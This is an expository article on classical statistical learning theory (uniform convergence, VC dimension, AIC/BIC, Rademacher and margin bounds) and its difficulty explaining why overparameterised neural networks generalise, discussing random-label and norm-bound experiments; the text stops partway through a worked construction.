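# Classical learning theory and the generalisation of deep networks

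## The learning problem and the two classical theories of it

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to a finite sample of data will perform on data outside the sample. Much of it dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when models were small. Deep neural networks, the models behind current image recognition and language systems, have far more adjustable parameters than the models those theorists considered, and they often do well on new data where the older theory gives no reason to expect it. Researchers still dispute whether that theory was wrong or was right about something else, partly because they call two separate bodies of work "classical".

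### One classifier and 50,000 images

Suppose an engineer wants to train a program to sort photographs into ten categories. The theory models the process that produces photographs and their correct labels as a probability distribution over image-label pairs, called the *data distribution*, and treats each example as an independent draw from it. Nobody knows this distribution, so the engineer has to work from a training set of 50,000 labelled images.

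The classifier is a neural network with a million *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A complete setting of the weights, w, gives a function f_w from images to labels. The rule that takes w to f_w is the *parameter-function map*, and the set of all functions that the architecture can express is the *hypothesis class*. In neural networks, different settings of the weights can give exactly the same function, so the map is not one-to-one.

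A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *training error* is the average loss on the training set, and the *test error* is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution:

training error = (1/n) Σ loss(f_w(x_i), y_i)

test error = E[loss(f_w(x), y)]

Here n is 50,000. The engineer can compute the training error exactly, but the test error depends on the unknown distribution, so she has to estimate it with images she kept out of training.

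A count of mistakes has no useful slope, so she trains on a smooth substitute, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. *Gradient descent* starts from random weights, finds the direction in which this loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats, often many thousands of times. The loss can be treated as a height above each point in the million-dimensional space of weights. This surface is called the *loss landscape*, and gradient descent moves downhill on it. With twenty weights for every image, the network is *overparameterised*, meaning it has more parameters than training examples. Typically a great many settings of the weights then reach zero training error, and gradient descent stops at one of them.

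### A small gap and a low test error

Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning, separates three questions that people often conflate when they discuss "performance". Approximation concerns the best test error that any function in the class could reach. Optimisation concerns how well the training procedure reduces the training error. Generalisation, in the narrow sense, concerns the *generalisation gap*, which is the test error minus the training error. A model with a small gap can still have a high test error if its training error is high.

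| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40% | 41% | 1 point |
| Network B | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| Gives the same label to every image | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Looks up training images, guesses on all others | 0% | 90% | 90 points |

Network B has five times the gap of network A but is far better. It will mislabel about 500 of 10,000 new photographs, while A will mislabel about 4,100. The constant classifier has the smallest gap but is useless (these figures are based on ten equally common categories). The lookup table, which Isola calls the filing cabinet, fits its training set as perfectly as network B does but has learned nothing.

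People use "generalises well" to mean either a small gap between training and test error or a low test error. This ambiguity is harmless only when the training error is zero, because the gap then equals the test error. Otherwise, a theorem about the gap can be true, and even tight, without helping an engineer choose between two models.

### Theorems about classes of functions

If somebody wrote down a classifier before seeing any of the 50,000 images, its training error would be a reliable estimate of its test error. By standard sampling theory, the two would differ by less than half a percentage point about 95 times in 100. This doesn't hold for a trained network, because the engineer used those same images to choose it. Isola's lecture lists Paul the octopus, who became famous for picking the winners of football matches, among its bad models. If enough animals guess, one of them will build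 up an excellent record by luck. A good fit is more likely to be due to luck when there are more candidates, and less likely when there is more data.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, gave this thought its general form. Bernoulli's theorem covers a single event: over many independent trials, the frequency of the event approaches its probability. They wanted to know when the same holds for a whole class of events at once, so that even the largest discrepancy in the class shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Read "event" as "this classifier makes a mistake". The frequency is then the training error and the probability is the test error, and the largest discrepancy is the worst gap anywhere in the hypothesis class. *Uniform convergence* is the name for training error being close to test error for every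 function in the class simultaneously. Their sufficient condition for it makes no reference to the data distribution. It depends on how many different ways the class can divide up a sample of a given size. (They also found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and that one does involve the distribution.)

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant took a different approach in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He called a class of programs learnable if some algorithm, for any distribution of examples, produces a program with small error with high probability, and does so in a feasible number of steps. This framework was later called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Valiant put much weight on the feasible number of steps, and the field that followed does too. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, is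 mainly about which functions efficient algorithms can learn. The other half of the definition, about how many examples the learner needs, is the relevant one for generalisation.

In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues joined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Leaving computing time aside, they proved that a class is learnable in Valiant's distribution-free sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. One of their examples is the concept of a man of "medium build", defined as a range of heights and a range of weights, which form a rectangle on a chart. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. By their formula, a sample of 480 men is enough to get the error below 5% with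 99% confidence, for any population of heights and weights.

None of these theorems involves a network's weights, its loss landscape or gradient descent. A class is a set of functions, so redesigning a network to give each function a thousand weight settings instead of one would not change the class, its VC dimension or the guarantee. The VC dimension also does not follow the number of parameters in general. Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, which is close to their parameter count, but classifiers on the real line that take the sign of sin(ax) have one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension.

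Blumer and colleagues also showed that when the VC dimension is finite and the true concept lies in the class, any procedure that always returns a member of the class consistent with the sample can learn the concept. This makes rectangles easier to learn. But the guarantee does not depend on which consistent function the procedure returns, and for an overparameterised network that choice may be the whole learning problem.

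### Scores based on a parameter count

Statisticians had meanwhile been working on a different question: given several models of different sizes, which one should you pick? Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, gives the degree of a polynomial as a typical case, and points out that choosing the model with the best fit invariably means choosing the biggest. Size has to carry a price. Hirotugu Akaike had proposed one in 1974, now the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and Schwarz proposed another, now the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

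AIC: choose the model with the largest log M − k

BIC: choose the model with the largest log M − (k/2) log n

M is the probability that the model assigns to the data at its best-fitting parameters, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. AIC is usually written as −2 times the form given here, and many authors also reverse the sign of BIC and look for the smallest value. With eight or more observations, BIC has a larger penalty per parameter than AIC.

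Schwarz's argument is Bayesian, and three of its terms recur throughout the later debate. Before seeing the data, the statistician fixes a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the weights. A common choice for networks is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights.

The *posterior* is the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule gives after the data are observed. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting assigns to the data, then rescales the products to sum to one.

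The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For the image classifier, it has a million rows and a million columns. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each of a million perpendicular directions, and an eigenvalue of zero means the loss has no curvature in that direction.

BIC approximates the logarithm of the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. The approximation relies on the loss having the shape that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes as an isolated quadratic bowl. There is one best setting of the parameters, and the loss rises as the square of the distance from it in every direction, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is positive. The loss provably has this shape for the family of models in Schwarz's paper, but applying the formula to other models requires assuming it.

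Models that satisfy it are *regular*. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives the usual test, which uses the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The model is regular where the matrix is positive definite, meaning that a small change to the weights in any direction changes the predictions, and *singular* elsewhere.

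For the image classifier, with a million weights and 50,000 images, BIC's penalty is about 5.4 million and AIC's is one million. A model with no weights, which guesses among the ten categories at random, has a log-likelihood of about −115,000, and no classifier's log-likelihood can exceed zero. Random guessing therefore scores far better on both criteria than a network with 5% test error, which rules out a raw count of weights as the measure of such a network's complexity. This doesn't refute Schwarz's result, which concerns a fixed model as the number of observations grows without limit, a situation very far from one with twenty weights per image.

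### The two charges

The *uniformity charge* is that guarantees covering a whole class of functions are the wrong notion of generalisation for trained networks. Such a guarantee has to cover the worst function in the class, and a class that can fit even randomly labelled images, as Isola notes networks often can, contains functions that generalise very badly. Gradient descent on real photographs may never come near them. The charge is consistent with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem, which bounds the largest gap in the class, but an engineer wants to know the gap of the one network she has.

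This objection applies to distribution-free learning theory but not to AIC or BIC, because neither guarantees anything about every function in a class. BIC approximates an average over the prior, where a very bad function counts only in proportion to its probability.

The *degeneracy charge* is that the quadratic picture of the loss landscape is false for neural networks. *Degeneracy* means that the loss does not change along some directions in weight space, or changes more slowly than a quadratic. A standard example uses the ReLU, a common network component that passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by any positive number, and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number, the network computes the same function as before. Every solution therefore lies on a curve of equally good solutions,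 so none is the isolated minimum of a quadratic bowl. Other degeneracies occur only at some points in weight space. For example, where a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the network's output.

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) criticises the use of the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve around its peak, and the practice of dividing by the determinant of the Hessian. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the division meaningless. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) calls BIC ill-defined in such cases. One can still compute it, but the argument that justified it as an approximation no longer applies.

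The degeneracy objection applies to regular asymptotic statistics but not to the VC theorems, which make no reference to a loss landscape. Writers often apply it to both. For example, Lakkapragada (2025) writes in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* that the singular nature of networks violates "core assumptions behind PAC bounds and asymptotic normality". This is true of asymptotic normality, the tendency of estimates to follow a bell curve as data accumulate, but not of PAC bounds. For large networks, PAC bounds are often *vacuous*, meaning weaker than what is true of any model, such as a bound of 150% on the error rate. The cause is the richness of the class of functions, so the VC bound would be just as vacuous if one could remove every redundant weight while keeping the same set of functions.

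Looser versions of the same claim are common. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) says that most results in "classic statistical learning theory" assume a regular model, and *The Loss Kernel* says that singular models break many assumptions of the "traditional" theory. Both statements are defensible if they mean the theory behind AIC and BIC, but they mislead a reader who thinks of Vapnik. The claim does bear on Vapnik's theory in one respect. Theorists often start from the number of weights when they estimate the VC dimension of a particular architecture, and redundancy among the weights may then make the estimate too high. A better calculation could correct the estimate without changing the theorem.

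Correcting BIC would not by itself answer the objection about uniformity. A corrected score would describe the posterior, but the engineer with the 50,000 images ran gradient descent. Levine says it is an open question whether singular learning theory predicts which solution gradient descent selects.

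## The classical account: guarantees that hold for every model in a class

The uniformity charge is an objection to guarantees that cover a whole class of functions. Theorists wanted such guarantees because a learner uses the same data both to choose a model and to judge it.

### Choosing and judging with the same data

Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label pictures as cats or dogs at random. All of them have a test error of 50%. On a training set of 100 pictures, their training errors will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the thousand will typically get about 34 pictures wrong. Anyone who picks that classifier and uses its training error as an estimate of its test error will be off by about 16 points.

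Taken alone, each model's training error is an unbiased estimate of its test error. But the lowest of a thousand training errors tends to be too optimistic, because the model that achieved it was probably selected partly for its luck on that sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the difficulty to using the same sample both to choose a model and to estimate its error.

One remedy is to test the chosen classifier on images kept out of training. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that this gives a tight guarantee, since the classifier is fixed before the test. But the engineer can only run the test on a finished classifier, so she can't use it to work out in advance how many images she will need. The test also doesn't explain why the classifier did well.

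The other remedy is uniform convergence. If every model in the class has a training error within 2 points of its test error, then so does the model the engineer chooses, whether she chooses it by lowest error, by gradient descent or arbitrarily.

### The bound for a finite class

Start with one function, fixed before anyone draws the data. Score each of the n training examples 1 if the function gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. These scores are independent, their average is the training error, and their expected value is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

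P(test error − training error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Now take a class H containing |H| functions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So

P(some function in H has a gap of at least ε) ≤ |H| exp(−2nε²)

Let δ be the risk of failure that the engineer will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in H therefore satisfies

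gap ≤ sqrt((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

(Zhao's version has 2|H| in place of |H|, because it also covers training errors that are too high.)

For the thousand random classifiers and 100 pictures, with δ at 5%, the formula gives a bound of 22 points. The real gap was about 16 points. The bound is fairly close because the classifiers guess independently of one another. When many functions in a class make nearly the same mistakes, their bad events overlap, and the union bound counts the overlap many times.

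The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so searching a much larger class loosens it only slightly. With 50,000 images, the bound is 1.0 point for a thousand classifiers and 1.3 points for a million. The logarithm is also related to description length, since ln|H| is at most b ln 2 if b bits are enough to specify any function in the class. Zhao treats the bound as a form of Occam's principle, in which a rule with a short description is unlikely to fit many examples by accident.

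A sharper bound holds for functions with no training errors at all. A function with test error ε gets through n independent examples without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). The same union bound then gives

test error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a million classifiers and 50,000 images, this is about 0.03%.

Uniform convergence also justifies choosing the function with the lowest training error, a rule known as empirical risk minimisation. Suppose every function in the class has a training error within ε of its test error. The chosen function's test error is then at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best function in the class, the one with the lowest test error, and that function's training error is at most ε above its test error. The chosen function's test error is therefore within 2ε of the lowest in the class.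 Even the best function may have a high test error, but as Sterkenburg stresses, the training error will then probably be high too, and the engineer can try a different class.

### Counting labellings instead of functions

A class with real-valued weights usually contains infinitely many functions, so the bound above is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the ways a class can label a finite set of points. For example, two lines that split the points the same way count as one.

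A class *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side, shatter three points at the corners of a triangle. The points have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all eight because a line can put all three points on one side or separate any one from the other two, and either side can carry either label.

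Four points always defeat it. If one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line can put one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. Other degenerate arrangements, such as three points in a row, fail as well. So the VC dimension is 3. (Three points in a row also can't be shattered, but this doesn't matter, since one shattered set of three is enough.)

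Once a set has more points than the VC dimension k, the number of labellings the class can produce grows far more slowly than the number of possible labellings. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds it by (en/k)^k for n points, where e is about 2.718. For 100 points in the plane, the exact form of the lemma shows that lines can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings.

The test error is still a problem, because it depends on every possible image and not only on the n in the sample. The standard proof replaces it with the error on a second sample of n fresh examples, called a ghost sample. If some function's training error is far from its test error, its error rates on the two samples will probably differ too. Only these 2n points now matter, so functions that agree on all of them can be treated as the same. For any one labelling of the points, randomly swapping examples between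 the two samples is very unlikely to produce a large difference in error rates. A union bound over the labellings then completes the proof, with a multiple of k ln(n/k) in place of ln|H|.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, state a version without the logarithm, in which the penalty is proportional to sqrt(k/n). The constants in such theorems can make the bounds loose. In the version that *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) quotes, 50,000 examples guarantee only that the gap is at most about 8 percentage points for lines in the plane. Theorists cared more about how the number of examples needed grows with the richness of the class.

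### Why the theory is exact for its own question

Some bounds are loose only because the proof is clumsy. In binary classification, the condition of finite VC dimension is not an accident of the proof, because its converse also holds. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) calls the result a central one in the field and gives it as an equivalence between three properties of a class:

- its VC dimension is finite;
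- it has uniform convergence, at a rate that doesn't depend on the data distribution;
- it is learnable in Valiant's distribution-free sense, computing time aside, where the learner now has to come close to the best function in the class.

Blumer and colleagues had assumed that the class contains the true concept. This version drops the assumption.

The converse has a short proof. Suppose a class shatters some set of 2n points. Let the data distribution pick among these points with equal probability, and let a fair coin toss fix each point's label in advance. Some function in the class matches all the labels, so the best test error in the class is zero. A learner with n examples has seen at most half of the points, and the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. On average it will get half of the unseen points wrong, so its expected test error is at least 25%. If the VC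 dimension is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, so no number of examples is enough.

No learning algorithm, including gradient descent and Bayesian averaging, can make a class of infinite VC dimension learnable on every distribution. Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, so the theory identifies exactly which classes can be learned without knowing anything about the distribution.

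The theorem requires, as a technical condition, that certain sets of samples be measurable, meaning that they have well-defined probabilities. This excludes cases like the one in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, where Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) constructed a class with VC dimension 1 and a learner that always fits its sample but can still have a test error of 100%, however large the sample. Networks with finitely many weights and standard activation functions satisfy the condition.

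Theorists wanted statements about the worst distribution mainly because nobody knows the real one. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson concede that distribution-free measures such as the VC dimension typically give conservative estimates, but point out that measures which depend on the distribution are no use to someone who doesn't know it. Learning theory also grew up next to computer science, where people usually judge an algorithm by its worst case. And proving bounds for every function in the class spared theorists from analysing the training procedure, which for neural networks was (and largely still is) the hardest part.

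### Fitting random signs

*Rademacher complexity* is a way to measure a class on the data at hand. Take the training inputs, throw away their labels, and toss a coin for each one to get a random sign σ_i, either +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs. Bartlett and Mendelson define the complexity of a class F as

R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of |(2/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i)| ]

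where the expectation is over the inputs and the coin tosses. For functions with outputs of +1 or −1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R_n(F)/2 + sqrt(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The middle term is about 10 points if the best function in the class still gets 45% of the random labels wrong. If the class always contains a function that matches the random labels perfectly, the term is 100 points and the guarantee is empty. Such a class could have fitted the real labels even if they contained no pattern, so its low training error is not evidence of a pattern.

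Bartlett and Mendelson show that this bound is never much worse than the VC bound. It can be far better, because it depends on where the inputs lie. Half-spaces in a million dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,000,001, but if all the images lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the class can label them only as half-spaces in ten dimensions would, so the penalty is smaller. They also prove that a single sample and a single round of coin tosses give a good estimate of R_n when the sample is large. Computing the estimate requires finding the function that best fits the noise, which is often a hard optimisation problem.

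### Where uniform guarantees succeed

The theory gives useful guarantees when the examples comfortably outnumber the VC dimension, as they can for Blumer and colleagues' rectangles and for low-degree polynomials. It also guided early work on neural networks. In a 1989 paper that Sterkenburg quotes, Yann LeCun and colleagues presented a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. They deliberately kept the number of free parameters low, and gave the smaller VC dimension as a reason to expect correct generalisation.

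An engineer doesn't have to choose one class beforehand either. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's rule of *structural risk minimisation* has her list classes of increasing richness, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3, and divide the allowed probability of failure δ among them. She then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and its class's penalty. The penalty is roughly a constant times sqrt((k + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / n), where k is the VC dimension of the class and w is the share of δ assigned to it. This gives her a mechanical way to trade off models too simple to fit the pattern against models rich enough to fit noise.

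Guarantees for classifiers with a large margin matter more for the later debate, because they can hold even when there are more parameters than examples. A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, where we assume that the weight vector w has length 1 and all inputs have length at most 1. Its *margin* on an example is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, counted as negative if the classifier mislabels the input. A *support vector machine* maximises the smallest margin on the training set, and a softer version handles data that no boundary separates.

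The Rademacher complexity of this class takes one line to work out. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of Σ σ_i x_i, so the maximum equals 2/n times the length of that sum. Random signs make the vectors largely cancel, and the average length is at most sqrt(n), not n. Hence R_n is at most 2/sqrt(n), whatever the number of dimensions. Putting this into Bartlett and Mendelson's margin theorem gives, for any margin γ fixed in advance,

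test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 4/(γ sqrt(n)) + sqrt(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 and δ at 5%, the last two terms come to about 18.5 percentage points. This guarantee is loose but not vacuous, and it holds even if each input has a million coordinates, in which case a bound that used only the VC dimension would be vacuous. So overparameterisation alone does not rule out uniform guarantees. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive sharp bounds of this type for linear predictors, including ones that limit the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of the weight vector.

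Later work found the best possible rate up to constant factors. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) improved the upper bound and gave a nearly matching lower bound, and Larsen and Schalburg's *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) closed the remaining gap. When every training example has margin at least γ, their bound on the test error shrinks roughly as ln(γ²n)/(γ²n). The proof reuses the finite-class argument. Because the margin is wide, one can randomly project the weight vector into far fewer dimensions and round it to a coarse grid without changing most of its predictions. The grid has finitely many points, so a union bound applies to them.

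Margin arguments extend to deep networks, but the resulting bounds can grow very quickly with depth. In a classical bound that Zhao presents, the complexity of a network with L layers contains the factor (cA)^(L(L+1)), where A limits the total absolute weight coming into each unit and c is a constant. With ten layers and cA equal to 2, this factor alone is about 10^33.

### A million weights

The network from the first section has a million weights. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, the class contains at most 2^32,000,000 functions, and ln|H| is about 22 million. With n = 50,000, the finite-class bound on the gap is sqrt(22,000,000 / 100,000), or about 15, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

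| Class, with 50,000 training images and δ = 5% | ln of its size | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 0 | 0.5 points |
| A million functions | 14 | 1.3 points |
| Eleven weights of 32 bits | 244 | 5 points |
| One function for each way of labelling the images with ten categories | 115,129 | 107 points |
| A million weights of 1 bit | 693,147 | 263 points |
| A million weights of 32 bits | 22 million | 1,489 points |

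To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the engineer could use only about eleven weights. Storing the weights less precisely lowers the bound, but even one bit per weight leaves it at 263 points. Counting settings that give the same function only once still leaves it at 107 points or more, because a network that can produce every labelling of its 50,000 training images must represent at least one function for each labelling.

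The VC dimension does not give a useful guarantee here either. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, 2017) studied ReLU networks used as binary classifiers. They showed that with W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. It therefore exceeds the number of weights by a factor that grows with depth. With a million weights and ten layers, WL is already ten million, compared with 50,000 images.

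Their lower bound comes from a network that uses its weights as a memory. Certain weights each store a string of labels in their binary digits. One part of the input selects a weight, another part selects a digit, and the later layers read that digit. Such a network can reproduce any table of labels. The VC dimension takes into account every network the architecture can represent, including this one, even though nobody expects gradient descent on photographs to produce it.

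A similar result holds for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW) for inputs of length T, with a nearly matching lower bound. They replaced the usual softmax attention, which spreads weight over many positions, with a version that attends only to the highest-scoring ones. The bound grows only logarithmically with input length, but slightly faster than linearly with the number of weights.

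Better constants would not fix this. Suppose the network's class shatters a set of 100,000 real photographs, and a coin toss decides whether each is labelled cat or dog. By the argument for the converse above, every learner that trains on 50,000 examples drawn from this set has an expected test error of at least 25%, even though some setting of the weights labels every photograph correctly. A guarantee that applies to every possible labelling has to allow for this one. Any useful guarantee for such a network must therefore use some fact about how real labels depend on real images.

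## The case that uniform guarantees are the wrong target

A bound that must hold for every labelling of the images is useless for a network with a million weights. But gradient descent might never reach the weights that memorise arbitrary labels. A bound on only the networks it does reach would then be enough. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training ordinary image classifiers on random labels.

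### Training on random labels

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each network was trained once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same step sizes and other settings. In the random version, a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck".

The two convolutional designs were a small version of Inception, with and without a rescaling step called batch normalisation, and a small version of the older AlexNet. The other two were fully connected networks, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units each.

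| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, weight decay | Test accuracy, true labels, no regularisation | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 86.03% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 83.00% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 77.36% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
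| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network reached at least 99.8% training accuracy on the true labels. They fitted the random labels almost as well, but their accuracy on new images was then no better than guessing. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

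*Regularisation* means anything an engineer adds to training to discourage a model from fitting noise. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, changed test accuracy by at most 1.3 points in the runs above. Training on randomly cropped images helped more, and Inception reached 89.05% with both methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models still generalise very well without any regulariser. This is fair for Inception but overstates how well the fully connected networks did, since they got nearly half of the new images wrong while fitting the training set perfectly.

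They also tried corrupting only a share of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the share grew. So a network can learn the pattern in the correct labels while it memorises the wrong ones. Training error also reached zero when they replaced the photographs with noise, either by scrambling each image's pixels separately or by drawing new pixels from a normal distribution. It began to fall sooner than with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images resemble one another less than photographs of the same kind of object do.

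The results on ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, were similar but less clear-cut. A full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without regularisation and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). On the true labels, its test accuracy was 77.84% with all regularisers and 59.80% with none, where guessing gives 0.1%. Regularisation added 18 points, but most of the accuracy did not depend on it. The one exception to the general finding was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10.

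Memorisation doesn't require networks this large. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. They first give each input a position on a line, using a weighted sum of its d numbers chosen so that no two inputs coincide. They then add one ReLU unit that switches on just before each position. The first unit affects every input, the second affects all but the first input, and so on. Setting the output weights from left to right therefore corrects the output for one input at a time without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

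### Which explanations the experiment rules out

Without regularisation, Inception's generalisation gap was about 14 points on the true labels and 90 points on the random ones. The two runs had the same architecture, training procedure, images and number of examples. Any bound that depends only on these factors gives the same value for both runs. That value must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so the bound cannot explain the 14-point gap on the true ones.

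This rules out explanations by VC dimension and by the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which must be close to its maximum here. It also rules out explanations by *uniform stability*, the most that replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss on any input. This maximum is taken over all datasets, so it is the same whether the labels are real or random. The experiment shows that explicit regularisation is not necessary for a fairly small generalisation gap.

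The experiment does not rule out bounds that use the trained weights or the margins, because these can differ between the two runs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, credit this caveat to Mikhail Belkin, who remarked that the experiment does not yet exclude margin bounds. Andrew Gordon Wilson has argued that bounds weighted by a prior can also accommodate the result.

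One objection is that theorists already knew this. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) dates the puzzle to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996 and by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014. Bartlett proved a bound for networks with smooth activation functions that depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. There would have been no need for such a bound if counting weights had worked. Neyshabur and colleagues argued from experiments that a network's size is not the main factor controlling its capacity.

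The reply is that nobody relied on the full class, because researchers hoped that training and regularisation would confine the learner to a much smaller *effective class*, the set of networks that the procedure can actually reach. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment counts against this. If the effective class were simple, every network in it would have a training error close to its test error. Random labels raise the test error to about 90%, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was zero.

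This argument works only against a single effective class that must cover both runs. Gradient descent might reach a small class of networks on real photographs and a far larger class on random labels. Much of the later theory tried to exploit this possibility with bounds that depend on a measured property of the trained network, usually a norm of its weights.

### Bounds that grow with more data

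In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether these newer bounds at least improve as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks, five layers deep and 1,024 units wide, on MNIST handwritten digits, with one example per gradient step. They stopped each run once the correct digit's score exceeded every other digit's by at least 10 on 99% of the training examples. The test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43, where n is the number of training examples.

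The bounds multiply two quantities, each measured separately. The first is the product of the layers' spectral norms, the most that each layer can stretch any input. This product grew in proportion to n, the number of training examples. The second is the distance the weights travel from their starting point, which grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Two prominent bounds, one from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and one from Neyshabur and colleagues, divide by the square root of n but still grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error to 37% of its former value and makes the bounds almost five times larger. An older bound based on the number of weights is also vacuous, but it shrinks as the amount of data increases.

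The bounds behaved better with larger batches of examples per step, so their growth depends partly on the training settings. A better norm might also avoid the growth. To look for one, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same starting weights on two independent training sets and measured the distance between the resulting weights. This distance might have stayed small if distance from the starting point had been the wrong measure, but it also grew with the training set size n. They suspected that gradient descent picks up something peculiar to each training set, which does little harm on new data but makes the bounds grow.

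### A class that contains only good classifiers

To find out whether any norm could help, they considered the best result that uniform convergence could give. Such a bound needs to hold only on a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and only for the functions that the learning algorithm outputs on those sets. The *tightest uniform bound* is the smallest ε for which the collection can be chosen so that, on every training set in it, each of these functions has a training error within ε of its test error.

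They then built a learning problem in which even this bound fails. Each input has two parts:

- The signal x₁ equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/sqrt(n).
- The noise x₂ consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 32/D. It has nothing to do with the label, and its squared length is about 32.

The learner is a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights are then

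w₁ = 2nu  and  w₂ = Σ y_i x₂,i

So w₁ points in exactly the right direction, while w₂ is the sum of the training set's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. An example's score is its label times the classifier's output, so the score is positive when the classifier is right. The signal always contributes 2n × 2 × (1/n) = 4 to the score. The noise's contribution depends on where the example comes from.

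| Example | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | 0 on average, standard deviation 32 sqrt(n/D) | about 4 |
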